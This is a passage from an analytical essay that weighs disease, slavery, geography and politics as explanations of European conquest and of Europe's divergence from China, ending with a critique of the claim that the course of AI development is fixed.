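Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the fleet that Narváez brought from Cuba. Koch and colleagues cite estimates that it killed 30 to 50 percent of the native population. The disease struck Tenochtitlan that autumn, after the Mexica had driven the Spaniards out, and killed Montezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, who had reigned for about 80 days.

But the Tlaxcalans had no more experience of smallpox than the Mexica. It killed Maxixcatzin, one of the lords who had favoured the Spanish alliance. Native Americans did most of the fighting on both sides, so the epidemic weakened both, though it largely spared the Spaniards. It also gave Cortés a political advantage, because some towns asked him to choose successors for the lords they had lost.

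Jones suggests that the Mexica might have coped better if smallpox had struck after Cortés's retreat instead of during the siege. This is close to what happened. Accounts that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún collected from Nahuatl speakers place the outbreak in the months after the retreat, and the siege began the following May. The Mexica had a few months to recover, but the city still fell after its enemies cut off its food and fresh water.

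Many of Mexico's worst losses came after the conquest. Koch and colleagues cite an estimate that an epidemic called *cocoliztli* killed 80 percent of the population between 1545 and 1548. Its cause is uncertain, although Åshild Vågene and colleagues reported in 2018 finding *Salmonella* DNA in the teeth of people buried in Oaxaca at about that time. Disease is a better explanation for why Spain could keep control of Mexico than for why Cortés won in 1521.

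The evidence for an epidemic in Peru before Pizarro arrived in 1532 is much weaker. Jones treats it as established that smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro, while Koch and colleagues write only that 30 to 50 percent of people in Inca territory "reportedly" died in the late 1520s. No European saw this epidemic, and the chroniclers who describe the death of the emperor Huayna Capac disagree about his symptoms. Robert McCaa and colleagues argued in 2004 that the sources do not support smallpox as the cause. Other researchers have proposed bartonellosis, an Andean disease that sand flies carry.

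The cause of Huayna Capac's death affects how much Pizarro's opportunity depended on chance. If smallpox killed him, the war between his sons was partly a result of contact with Europeans, and later expeditions might have found similar disorder. If a local disease killed him, Pizarro was lucky in his timing. Either way, disease did not leave Atahualpa short of soldiers at Cajamarca.

### What "no immunity" means

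The usual explanation is what the historian Alfred Crosby named a "virgin soil" epidemic in 1976, in which a disease reaches people who have never been exposed to it and are therefore almost defenceless. Diamond goes further and writes that Native Americans had neither immune nor genetic resistance. Jones objects that phrases such as "no immunity" do not distinguish between inherited resistance, protection from childhood infection, and the effects of hunger and exhaustion.

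The evidence for inherited resistance is poor. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, which left little time for natural selection to make Europeans much more resistant by 1500. Diamond cites a study in India in which children with type A blood were more likely to catch smallpox and die of it. Nearly all Native Americans have type O, so on this evidence they should have had an advantage. The immunologist Francis Black found that isolated peoples of the Amazon respond normally to measles and to several vaccines. He suggested instead that their immune systems may be unusually alike, so a virus adapted to one person is already well adapted to the next. This is plausible, but nobody can test it on the populations of 1520.

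Childhood infection is a better explanation. Smallpox returned to Iceland in 1707 after a long absence and, by the figures Jones uses, killed about 18,000 of 50,000 people in one year. Icelanders had European ancestry, but few of them had caught the disease as children. When most adults fall ill at once, few people are left to fetch water, nurse the sick or bring in the harvest. Native Americans faced the same problem however the colonists behaved. But this explanation applies mainly to diseases such as smallpox and measles, which people usually catch only once, and less to pneumonia and dysentery, which they can catch repeatedly.

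Jones also argues that Diamond's book, despite its opposition to racism, contains a racial theory, because it claims that Europeans and Native Americans had come to differ in their inherited immunity. Diamond does make this claim, and it does not fit well with his statement that biological differences between peoples explain nothing about history's course. But he could drop it without much loss, because his account of the conquests works just as well if most Spaniards had caught smallpox as children, and so become immune, and no Native Americans had.

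Several diseases together can cause losses far beyond Iceland's. Koch and colleagues list eight major diseases in the Americas and suppose that each killed 30 percent of the people still alive. About 6 percent of the population (0.7⁸) would then survive. Disease could therefore have caused a loss of about 94 percent, but only if the population never recovered between epidemics.

### War, forced labour and slavery

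Jones's main evidence against an inevitable collapse is that losses varied greatly from place to place. He uses figures from the geographer Linda Newson, who compared populations before and after contact.

| Region | Population before contact, for each person left afterwards | Share of population lost |
|---|---|---|
| Peruvian coast | 58 | 98% |
| Nicaragua | 40 | 98% |
| Honduras | 24 | 96% |
| Chiapas, southern Mexico | 5.1 | 80% |
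| Peruvian highlands | 3.4 | 71% |

Jones thinks social conditions most likely explain such differences. But part of the explanation must be geographic, because losses in both Peru and Mexico depended on elevation, and malaria and many parasites thrive in hot lowlands. Even the smallest loss in the table is very large.

Comparisons between similar places, or of one place over time, are more helpful. In what is now Belize, the Maya of Lamanai, who were under close Spanish control, died at higher rates than the more isolated Maya of Tipu. Matthew Liebmann and colleagues reported in 2016 that the population of the Jemez region of New Mexico collapsed only after Franciscans founded missions there in the 1620s, some 80 years after Spaniards first arrived. A brief visit may not have brought smallpox, whereas missions brought regular contact. But missions also gathered people into crowded settlements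 and took their labour.

Such conditions make infections deadlier. Lack of vitamin A raises the death rate from measles, and lack of protein weakens the immune system. People from the Old World were also vulnerable. By Jones's figures, smallpox killed nearly 40 percent of the Union soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War, and measles killed 40 percent of infected soldiers during the Prussian siege of Paris.

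*Beyond Germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund 2015), a collection on North America, extends this criticism. It accepts that the diseases were devastating but argues that others have exaggerated their effect, because war, enslavement and the loss of land helped to cause epidemics and made them worse. *Devastation beyond germs* (Decker 2017) summarizes the collection's argument as a claim that the virgin-soil hypothesis alone does not explain the population loss. Kelton had argued earlier, in *Epidemics and Enslavement* (2007), that smallpox swept the North American Southeast only in the 1690s, when the English trade in native captives connected communities that had previously had little contact.

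The Caribbean is the strongest case for ranking slavery above disease as a cause of native population decline. A Spanish census of 1508 counted 60,000 native people on Hispaniola, but smallpox did not reach the island until 1518. If 300,000 people had lived there in 1492, which is far below some estimates, the population had fallen by 80 percent a decade before smallpox arrived. In *The Other Slavery* (2016), the historian Andrés Reséndez blames mainly enslavement, overwork in the gold mines and hunger. Other diseases probably contributed, since Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak on the island to the 1490s.

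Reséndez estimates that colonists enslaved between 2.5 and 5 million Native Americans from 1492 to 1900. Even if all of them had died by 1600, their deaths would account for less than a tenth of the loss that Koch and colleagues calculate. His explanation for Hispaniola therefore cannot simply apply to the whole hemisphere, although slave raids also spread disease and drove people from their fields.

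### Did livestock produce the diseases?

Genetic evidence supports the livestock theory well for measles but poorly for several other diseases. The theory still has supporters. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, for example, traces measles, mumps and tuberculosis mainly to cattle, and smallpox to horses.

Measles is closely related to rinderpest, a cattle disease. Researchers estimate when the two viruses separated by counting the differences between their genes and dividing by the rate at which they build up. In *Origin of measles virus* (2010), Furuse, Suzuki and Oshitani got a date in the eleventh or twelfth century AD. *History of the measles epidemics in Colombia* favours an estimate of AD 899. In 2020, Ariane Düx and colleagues sequenced the virus from a lung that Berlin doctors had preserved in 1912 and moved the date back to about the sixth century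 BC. Clark and Sinn (2026) adopt this earlier date in *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus*.

The estimates differ so much because the virus changes quickly. Furuse and colleagues found a rate of at least 0.0006 changes per site per year. At that rate, two separate lineages would together accumulate 2 × 900 × 0.0006, or about 1.1, changes per site over 900 years. Many sites would have changed more than once, hiding the earlier changes. Harmful changes also tend to disappear over time, so a rate based on recent samples makes old separations look too recent. Düx and colleagues allowed for this, which is a good reason to prefer their date.

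Even the earlier date is nearly 8,000 years after people domesticated cattle. Measles needs a connected population of 250,000 to 500,000 to keep circulating, according to *Detection of Ancient Viruses and Long-Term Viral Evolution*, so it needed large cities and their surroundings as well as cattle. The valley around Tenochtitlan probably had enough people too, but it had no cattle. Measles therefore fits Diamond's theory well if dense population counts for as much as livestock.

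The evidence on tuberculosis contradicts the theory. Tournier (2020) writes in *Pandemic Legion History More Complex than Previously Thought* that the bacterium infected people before they farmed. It also reached the Americas before Columbus. Kirsten Bos and colleagues reported in 2014 that strains from three Peruvian skeletons about 1,000 years old most resembled those that infect seals and sea lions. The closest known relatives of the smallpox virus infect camels and an African gerbil, so its ancestor may have lived in rodents.

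| Disease | Evidence about its origin | Support for a Eurasian livestock origin |
|---|---|---|
| Measles | Close relative of a cattle virus | Strong |
| Influenza | Strains in birds and pigs | Moderate |
| Smallpox | Relatives in camels and an African gerbil | Uncertain |
| Tuberculosis | In people before farming, and in the Americas before 1492 | Weak |
| Bubonic plague | Wild rodents and their fleas | Weak |
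| Falciparum malaria | African apes | None |
| Yellow fever | African monkeys | None |

The largest survey of ancient infections supports the livestock theory more generally. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) searched for pathogens in DNA from the teeth and bones of 1,313 people who lived over a span of about 37,000 years. They found diseases of animal origin only from about 6,500 years ago, with a peak about 5,000 years ago, when herders from the steppe were spreading across Europe. They suggest these herders may have carried diseases to which they were partly immune, much as Europeans later did in the Americas.

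The survey does not test for most of the diseases that mattered in the Americas. Its method cannot detect RNA viruses such as measles and influenza. It found no tuberculosis, which is hard to detect in such remains, and only one person with a probable smallpox virus, from Viking Age Norway. About 77 percent of the people sampled came from western Eurasia and none from the Americas, so the survey cannot show that Eurasians had more diseases than Native Americans did.

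The starting date of 6,500 years ago is probably too late as well. *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* describes an 8,000-year-old sheep infected with the bacterium that causes brucellosis, a disease that Sikora and colleagues could not reliably identify. Farmers may have caught brucellosis from their flocks long before it became visible in human remains.

Geography explains the diseases less directly than Diamond thinks. Some came from livestock, but many came from wild animals and became permanent human diseases because Eurasia and Africa had large, connected populations. Farming and centuries of trade and city-building made such populations possible.

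### Where disease kept Europeans out

In tropical Africa, disease worked against the Europeans. The historian Philip Curtin found that British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone between 1819 and 1836 died at a rate of about 483 per thousand each year, compared with about 15 per thousand for soldiers in Britain and about 30 per thousand for African soldiers serving in Sierra Leone. Malaria and yellow fever killed most of the Europeans. Many Africans had survived both diseases in childhood, and some also had inherited protection against malaria, such as the sickle-cell trait. Natural selection for resistance to malaria in Africa is much better established than selection for resistance to smallpox in Europe.

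Africans had also long been exposed to smallpox and other Eurasian diseases, so Europeans had no disease advantage like the one they had in Mexico. Diamond recognizes this, and uses tropical disease to explain why Europeans divided up most of Africa so much later than the Americas. The African case is consistent with the claim that environment matters, but it shows that Eurasian farmers did not always bring the deadlier germs, and that some deadly diseases, such as malaria and yellow fever, owed little to livestock.

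Medicine then made disease less of a barrier to Europeans in Africa. About a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger in 1841 died. William Baikie led another in 1854, gave his men regular doses of quinine, and lost none of them. Quinine, which protects against malaria, comes from the bark of an Andean tree, so a plant from the Americas helped Europeans conquer Africa. Europeans controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine-tenths in 1914. Quinine made the conquest easier, as did steamships and machine guns, but it gave no government a reason to conquer.

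The same diseases could also work against Europeans in the Americas. Slave ships carried yellow fever to the Caribbean, and J. R. McNeill's *Mosquito Empires* (2010) describes how it destroyed one newly arrived army after another there. In 1802 and 1803, yellow fever killed much of the French force Napoleon sent to Saint-Domingue, which helped the formerly enslaved population win independence as Haiti.

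### Structural deaths and colonial deaths

Almost any lasting contact between the hemispheres, even peaceful trade, would have brought Old World diseases such as smallpox, measles and influenza to the Americas. A smallpox epidemic in a large population without previous exposure would probably have killed a quarter or more of the people, as in Iceland. These losses were largely structural, because no ruler in 1500 knew how to prevent them.

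A lasting loss of 90 percent is much harder to treat as structural. Europe lost 30 to 50 percent of its people to the Black Death, but its population eventually recovered even though plague kept returning. Native Americans faced more new diseases in quick succession, and they also lost land, food and control over their labour. Invented but plausible figures show how much this could matter. Suppose four major epidemics strike in a century.

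| Conditions | Population left after a century | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each epidemic kills 30%, and the population otherwise grows by 0.5% a year | 40% | 60% |
| Each epidemic kills 30%, with no growth in between | 24% | 76% |
| Hunger and overwork raise each death toll to 45%, with no growth in between | 9% | 91% |

With a starting population of 60.5 million, the first and last rows differ by about 18 million people alive in 1600. This is not an estimate of how many people colonial policy killed, because the number of epidemics and their death rates varied from place to place. Historians also cannot attribute every death to just one of the two causes. For example, if a hungry miner died of measles but would have survived with enough food, both measles and hunger caused his death.

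Many of the conditions that made disease worse were official policy. In the 1570s the viceroy of Peru, Francisco de Toledo, ordered more than a million Andeans to move into planned towns, where infections could spread more easily, and sent thousands of men each year to the silver mines of Potosí. Spanish rulers also knew they had alternatives. The Crown banned the enslavement of Native Americans in 1542, after Bartolomé de las Casas and others protested for decades, but Reséndez shows that colonists continued it for centuries under other names.

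## Why Europe expanded and China did not

The Chinese shared the crops, livestock and resistance to disease that Diamond emphasizes, so these cannot explain why Europeans conquered overseas and the Chinese did not. He therefore needs a second geographical cause, one that distinguishes Europe from the rest of Eurasia.

### Diamond's case for division

Diamond's *Disunity is strength* (Prospect, 1997) attributes Europe's lead to its political division, and that division to its geography. Europe has five large peninsulas (Greece, Italy, Iberia, Denmark, and Norway with Sweden), and each developed its own languages and governments. Britain and Ireland are islands large enough to have done the same. The Alps, Pyrenees and Carpathians separate other regions, and none of Europe's scattered areas of good farmland was big enough to dominate the rest for long. Europe had about 1,000 independent states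 in the fourteenth century and still had about 500 in 1500.

China has a smoother coast than Europe, and its two largest islands, Taiwan and Hainan, are each less than half the size of Ireland. The Yellow River and the Yangzi connect the coast with the interior, and travel between the two rivers is fairly easy. China's first emperor united its most productive regions in 221 BC, and Diamond notes that every later period of division ended in reunification.

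He argues that division helped Europe because nobody could stop an innovation everywhere. If one state neglected a new weapon or machine, another took it up, and its neighbours had to follow or risk conquest. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections*, attributes a similar argument to William McNeill's *The Pursuit of Power* (1982). In McNeill's version, European rulers were no fonder of free markets and free expression than other rulers, but merchants and writers suppressed by one king could move to a neighbouring kingdom.

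Diamond explains the Middle East differently. He argues that its people cleared the forests and let salt build up in irrigated fields, in a climate too dry for the land to recover. Northern Europeans treated their land no more wisely, but they had enough rain for it to recover.

### The Ming fleets

Diamond's main example is the end of China's great voyages. Between 1405 and 1433, Ming emperors sent seven fleets across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. By his account, each fleet had hundreds of ships, up to 400 feet long, and as many as 28,000 men, though many historians doubt that wooden ships that long could have crossed an ocean. Court eunuchs had organized and commanded the voyages. Their opponents won a power struggle, then stopped the fleets, dismantled the shipyards and banned ocean-going ships. Because China was united, their decision applied to every port.

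He contrasts this with Columbus, who found a sponsor only at the fifth attempt. Suppose each ruler has an even chance of rejecting a useful venture. A continent under one ruler would then miss half of these ventures, but five independent rulers would all reject the same venture only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵).

Columbus is a weaker example than this calculation suggests, because only one of the four refusals came from outside Spain. The king of Portugal turned him down, and Diamond says two Spanish noblemen and then the Spanish monarchs did too, though the monarchs later changed their minds. The Portuguese also had a good reason to refuse, since Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. Diamond has better evidence in the six other European states that began founding American colonies after they saw Spain's new wealth.

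The end of the fleets was also less final than he claims. Private Chinese merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia despite the bans, and the court legalized much of this trade in 1567. A century later, Zheng Chenggong had enough ships to take Taiwan from the Dutch.

The fleets might not have led to overseas conquests even if they had continued. The emperors sent them mainly to display Ming power and persuade foreign rulers to pay tribute. Their crews fought in Sumatra and Sri Lanka but founded no colonies. Europeans were looking for a sea route to Asian spices and silk, which Chinese merchants could already buy closer to home. Political division may explain why nobody could stop Europe's voyages, but not why Europeans wanted to make them.

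### Blaut on plains and despots

Blaut thinks Diamond is wrong about both the landforms and the history. Peninsulas and separate core areas are typical of southern Europe, but most of the economic and technological changes of the last 500 years happened in the north and west. A plain runs through that region from France to Russia, and Blaut sees no serious indentation in the coast between Bordeaux and Bremen. He overlooks Brittany, a large peninsula that did not formally join France until 1532. But his main point is strong, because no mountain range or arm of the sea separated France, the Low Countries, the northern German states and Poland from one another.

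Blaut also accuses Diamond of reviving "Oriental despotism", the old European theory that Asian civilizations had always been despotic and that only Europeans understood freedom. In this theory, China's terrain produced a single empire, whose subjects had no neighbouring state to flee to, so the emperor could tax them heavily and stifle invention. Blaut replies that European states were usually more despotic than China, and that too few people moved between them to make rulers behave better. He adds that China never stagnated, and that Europe did not overtake it in technology, markets or living standards until perhaps the later eighteenth century.

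Diamond could drop the comparison of despots and keep most of his argument, which requires only that one government's mistake can affect a whole empire. But the stereotype seems to have misled him when he lists Europe's avoidance of "crushing taxation" among the causes of its rise. Eighteenth-century Britain collected far more tax per person than China did.

Blaut also suggests that China was usually more peaceful than Europe and that peace is better for development. Peace may well be better for living standards, but if war improves weapons, as in Hoffman's tournament model, constant fighting could have made Europeans poorer and also better able to conquer others.

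Another objection is that Diamond, for most of his book, treats barriers to the spread of crops and ideas as a handicap, yet China had fewer barriers than Europe and fell behind. He answers that technology develops fastest where regions are moderately connected, and places India below the best level of connectedness, Europe near it and China above it. Blaut finds this tortuous. The idea of a best level in the middle is coherent, since plants can also have too little water or too much. But Diamond did not measure connectedness before deciding where each region belonged, and almost any three cases will fit a curve that rises and then falls.

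### Measuring the mountains and the coasts

Hoffman did take measurements. The first table below compares Europe, excluding Russia, with China. For the first two measures, China's borders are roughly those of the Tang and Ming dynasties, without Tibet and other high western regions acquired later. The World Bank's figure covers modern China.

| Definition of mountainous land | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
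| More than 1,000 metres high | 33% | 6% |
| Slope steeper than 15 degrees | 31% | 3% |
| World Bank classification | 37% | 11% |

China is much more mountainous than Europe by all three definitions, the opposite of what Diamond's argument seems to require. Hoffman finds that the only national borders in Europe that match major mountain ranges are Spain's with France and Italy's with its northern neighbours.

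Diamond is right that Europe's coast is more indented than China's. By one of Hoffman's measures, a straight line between two points on land has a 41 percent chance of crossing the shoreline in Europe and a 6 percent chance in China. Another measure divides the area of the land by the area inside a rubber band stretched around it, so a perfectly smooth, rounded continent would score 1. China scores 0.68 and Europe 0.60, a much smaller difference than on the first measure.

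Hoffman doubts that the indented coast kept Europe divided. A peninsula is easy to defend only if enemies cannot land on its shores, and invaders often landed on Europe's. Vikings and Muslims raided and conquered by sea, and England alone suffered eight successful invasions between 1066 and 1485. By that theory, Italy should also have united early, but it did not unite until the nineteenth century, and Iberia still contains two large countries.

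Hoffman also tests a political explanation, that European kings spared defeated rivals because they were often related, which kept small states alive. If so, defeated rulers should have lost their thrones less often in western Europe than elsewhere. But he finds almost no difference among the major powers of Eurasia between 1500 and 1800.

### A simulated Eurasia

Averages can mislead, because a mountain range may protect a country if it runs along the edge but divide it if it runs across the middle. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines where the obstacles and the good farmland are. It divides the world's land outside Antarctica into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. It defines China as the land south of the Great Wall, which covers 1,415 hexagons, and Europe as the land west of a line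 from St Petersburg to Trieste, which covers 1,285.

Every cell starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs to AD 1500 in steps of five years. Cells with productive farmland are more likely to enter a border conflict, usually with a productive neighbour. If state 1 and state 2, with total farm productivity Y₁ and Y₂, fight over a border, state 1 takes the disputed cell with probability

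Y₁/(Y₁ + Y₂) × 1/(1 + d)

where d measures how far rugged ground, heat or cold hinders an army in the more difficult of the two cells. The researchers set d at 2 for very rugged ground, because studies of past battles suggest that such terrain roughly doubles a defender's strength. The next table shows what this does to a war between states with productivities of 30 and 10.

| Ground | Stronger state gains a cell | Weaker state gains a cell | Border stays the same |
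|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and mild (d = 0) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Very rugged (d = 2) | 25% | 8% | 67% |

A state that wins a cell becomes stronger in its next war, so early success tends to lead to more. But border cells can break away, especially where the terrain is difficult and the state has a long frontier. Wars across narrow seas are much rarer than wars on land, and wars across more than 330 kilometres of water are impossible.

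The researchers measure unification by squaring each state's share of a region's cells and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if one state holds everything and 0.2 if five states have equal shares. China's average score over 30 runs passes 0.5 after about 1,500 simulated years and approaches 1 by the end. Europe's is still about 0.2 in AD 1500.

They then remove obstacles, differences in farmland, or both.

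| What varies across the map | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles and farmland | Unites | Stays divided |
| Obstacles only | Unites | Stays divided |
| Farmland only | Unites | Unites a few centuries later |
| Neither | Unites at about the same pace as Europe | Unites at about the same pace as China |

In the simulation, China usually unites from the north. The North China Plain is flat, productive and close to other fertile plains, so a state that controls it can overwhelm the more rugged south. Europe's best farmland is scattered, and mountains near the centre of western Europe separate several regions of similar strength. Geography also partly answers Blaut's point about the North European Plain. That plain is open, but it is long and narrow, and armies can invade it from several directions, while highlands and the sea protect the flanks of the North China Plain.

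Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that either obstacles or farmland, on its own, can produce a united China and a divided Europe. Their evidence is stronger for obstacles. When only farmland differs in their model, an empire from the east eventually conquers the west and unites Europe, so farmland explains a delay in unification more than a lasting division. The obstacles include heat, cold and the sea as well as mountains, so the result does not show that mountains alone would be enough.

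### How much the simulation explains

The simulation reproduces some well-known empires poorly. It does not produce a Roman Empire, even when the researchers improve the Mediterranean climate or give the Romans a military advantage. With both changes, larger Mediterranean empires appear but do not regularly expand beyond the Alps. The simulation does not produce the Mongol Empire either. China first united in 221 BC, some 700 years before simulated China passes 0.5. The researchers reply that the first emperors did not fully control the south, which is true, but the state they ruled was still far larger than any in the typical simulation at that date.

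The first results were poor outside Eurasia. Large states appeared across sub-Saharan Africa, and empires arose in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and Peru. The researchers got better results by delaying conquest and lowering farm productivity in Africa, and by allowing for the slow spread of maize and the use of seabird droppings as fertilizer in the Andes. These corrections are reasonable, but the researchers chose them after seeing the errors, so the improved fit is weak evidence for the theory. The contrast between China and Europe is more reliable because it held under many changes to the data and the rules of war.

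The simulation also leaves much to chance. Which state wins a given war, and when, varies from run to run, and the researchers call a state's rise to dominance "neither fluke nor destiny". On the four-step scale, this supports the claim that environment made a broad outcome very likely in China and Europe, but not that it fixed the details. The contrast between a united China and a divided Europe is also easy to exaggerate. In a passage on P2P Foundation's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Peter Turchin notes that Rome, Charlemagne and Napoleon all united large parts of Europe, and that China was not always under one state. By a count that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite, China was united for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BC and 1911, or 54 percent.

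The larger problem is that the simulation cannot explain why having many states led to empires on other continents. It stops in 1500 and does not model improvements in weapons or ships, so it can explain only why Europe had many states. Southeast Asia was even more divided than Europe, and eighteenth-century India had warring states, but neither conquered other continents. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that Europe benefited from medium-sized states, large enough to survive but too small to dominate. That is plausible, but they do not test it.

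Hoffman sees a more direct role for geography in shipbuilding. Portugal lay between the Mediterranean and the Atlantic, and its shipwrights combined features of ships from both in the caravel and the larger carrack. These ships could explore the African coast and sail against the wind better than the Asian ships they later met. But he also credits politics, because Portuguese kings and nobles supported the voyages partly to continue their war against Muslims beyond Iberia.

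### Rome and the steppe

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the decisive fact about Europe is that nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. China's early empires collapsed too, but later dynasties repeatedly reunited the country. Scheidel examines the rulers who might have restored a European empire, from Justinian in the sixth century to Napoleon, and finds that none had a realistic chance of making it last.

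His explanation gives institutions a larger role than Diamond's does. In western Europe after Rome, kings gradually lost the power to tax and rewarded their followers with land instead, which made it hard to pay for a large army. Lords, bishops and self-governing towns then acquired powers that kings could not easily take back. Rulers in northern China kept registering and taxing households even when the country was divided, so a conqueror could take over a working state.

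The simulation supports Scheidel's conclusion but not necessarily his reasons. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues start from the real map of AD 250 and add random political crises, the Roman Empire never returns after it collapses, while China reunites after every collapse. They get a similar result when they start from an invented map in which China is divided into seven and Europe has a state the size of Charlemagne's empire. Because the simulation leaves out bishops, towns and tax registers, it shows that geography could have been enough to prevent a second Rome, but not that institutions were unimportant.

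Scheidel also gives weight to distance from the steppe, which Turchin considers the most important cause. The steppe is a belt of grassland running from Ukraine to Manchuria, and its mounted herders could raid farming societies on its edge. In his review of Hoffman, Turchin argues that these raids threatened China as a whole, giving its people a strong reason to stay united. Western Europe was mostly out of reach, so its would-be empires had no common enemy to hold them together and soon broke up. Russia fits this theory well, since it borders the steppe and became by far the largest state in Europe.

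Hoffman argues that China's size, a product of politics, created the nomad threat rather than the reverse, because a large state is more likely to extend to the edge of the dry country where herders live. The first great nomad confederation, the Xiongnu, formed around 209 BC, just after China united, which gives him some support. But kingdoms in northern China were already building walls against mounted raiders a century earlier. China's size and the nomad threat probably reinforced each other. If so, the steppe helps explain why China first united, but less than it helps explain why China kept reuniting.

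Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues find that adding the steppe to their model makes China unite only slightly faster. But they treat the steppe mainly as an easy route and a different kind of farmland, so they don't fully test Turchin's theory, in which constant danger also makes states better organized.

Wars with the Mongols on the steppe frontier may also explain why the Ming ended their ocean voyages. In a discussion below Turchin's review of Hoffman, a reader suggested that these wars occupied the Chinese fully, and Turchin agreed. The threat was serious enough that Mongols captured the emperor in 1449. But the Ming had paid for both fleets and steppe campaigns for years, so the wars made the voyages harder to afford but not impossible. If this explanation is even partly right, the decision that Diamond treats as an accident of court politics had a geographical cause, and a second fleet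 programme might have ended the same way.

### Coal and American land

Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, doubts that Europe had any general lead before the late eighteenth century. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he argues that the Yangzi delta, China's richest region, had living standards, life expectancy and markets much like England's until about 1750. Both regions were also running short of land, which had to supply food, fuel, fibre and timber. England then escaped the shortage with the help of coal and the Americas, and the delta did not.

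English coal lay near towns and navigable water. The mines tended to flood, so steam engines were worth using to pump them out even though early ones wasted a lot of fuel. They were most profitable at the mine itself, where coal was cheapest, and engineers gradually improved them through use. China had plenty of coal, but most of it was in the north and north-west, far from the craftsmen of the Yangzi delta. The mines there were drier, and the greater danger was fire, which steam pumps would not have prevented.

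Pomeranz measures the benefit of both resources in "ghost acres", the extra land Britain would have needed without them. Replacing American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, and replacing coal with firewood in 1815 would have taken about 15 million acres of woodland. Great Britain covers about 57 million acres in total.

These figures overstate what Britain needed, because without cheap cotton people would have bought fewer clothes rather than raised enough sheep to replace it all with wool. In the discussion of his review of Hoffman, Turchin agreed with a reader that most imported food arrived too late to explain Europe's lead by 1800. But Pomeranz relies more on cotton than on food, and cotton imports were already growing quickly by then.

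Later research has cast doubt on his claim that the two regions were equal. Bozhong Li and Jan Luiten van Zanden (2012) compared part of the Yangzi delta with the Netherlands in the 1820s. Farmers were about equally productive, but income per person was almost twice as high in the Netherlands, because Dutch industry and services were much more productive. The Netherlands had little coal, so coal cannot be the whole reason for the difference. The comparison suggests that parts of north-western Europe had an earlier lead, though it does not rule out a late divergence between the delta and England.

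Coal is the geographical part of Pomeranz's explanation, but the deposits had been there throughout history and became decisive only when people had a use for steam. Their closeness to a growing economy was luck, in that nobody had planned it and no theory of European farming or politics would have predicted it. Europeans gained American land through empire, taking it from its inhabitants and making enslaved Africans grow much of the cotton. By 1830 the United States was independent and British mills had to buy their cotton there, but earlier colonization had created the plantations.

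Europeans gained the land by conquest, so it cannot explain how the conquests began, and steam power came too late to explain it either. Industry explains much more of what followed. In 1841, during the First Opium War, the British steamship *Nemesis* attacked junks and forts on the Pearl River, near where Ming warships had defeated the Portuguese in 1521, and the Chinese had nothing that could stop it.

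## The argument that the course of AI development is fixed

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, use Cortés's meeting with the Aztecs as evidence about the future of AI. They point out that the Spanish and the Aztecs had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had kings, tax officials, irrigated fields and cities with rectangular street grids. They infer that technology follows much the same course wherever people develop it, and that AI will eventually do virtually all human work whatever anyone decides now.

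The claim that the course of AI development is fixed is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a set course and shapes society whatever people choose. Like geographic explanations of European expansion, it is a structural argument, but it is based on physics and economic incentives instead of crops and coastlines. Diamond, however, was explaining a result he already knew, whereas nobody yet knows how AI will turn out.

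### The tech tree

A "tech tree" is a diagram, familiar from strategy games, in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Barnett and his co-founders hold that people discover this tree rather than design it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the valley floor. On the four-step scale, this is a claim about the broad outcome, since they expect only "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order".

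As part of their evidence, the founders point out that people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The founders think AI fits this pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

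Such cases show that no single inventor was necessary. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But they don't show that society could have taken only one path, because Hall and Héroult belonged to the same scientific world and had learned the same chemistry. Rival AI companies also draw on the same published research and use similar chips, so the resemblance between their models is weak evidence about what a differently organized industry would have built. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything people could have invented but didn't.

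Societies that had no contact are better evidence, because neither could copy the other. Besides comparing the Aztecs with the Spanish, the founders cite writing, which people developed on clay in Mesopotamia and on bark paper in Mesoamerica. They compare this with vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved similar eyes separately, and conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. But they picked out the similarities after looking at both societies, and they left out the steel, horses and ocean-going ships of the Spanish, which mattered a good deal in the conquest of the Aztecs in 1521.

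The founders argue that governments have been able to restrict some technologies because good substitutes existed. Countries could do without nuclear power because they could burn coal or gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Human cloning looks like an exception, but the founders reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

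The founders argue that full automation offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean faster but still needs someone in every room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. They therefore expect tools that assist workers to do well for a while and then lose to machines that replace workers. They welcome this, mainly for the medical progress and material abundance they expect, and end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

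### Competition as the mechanism

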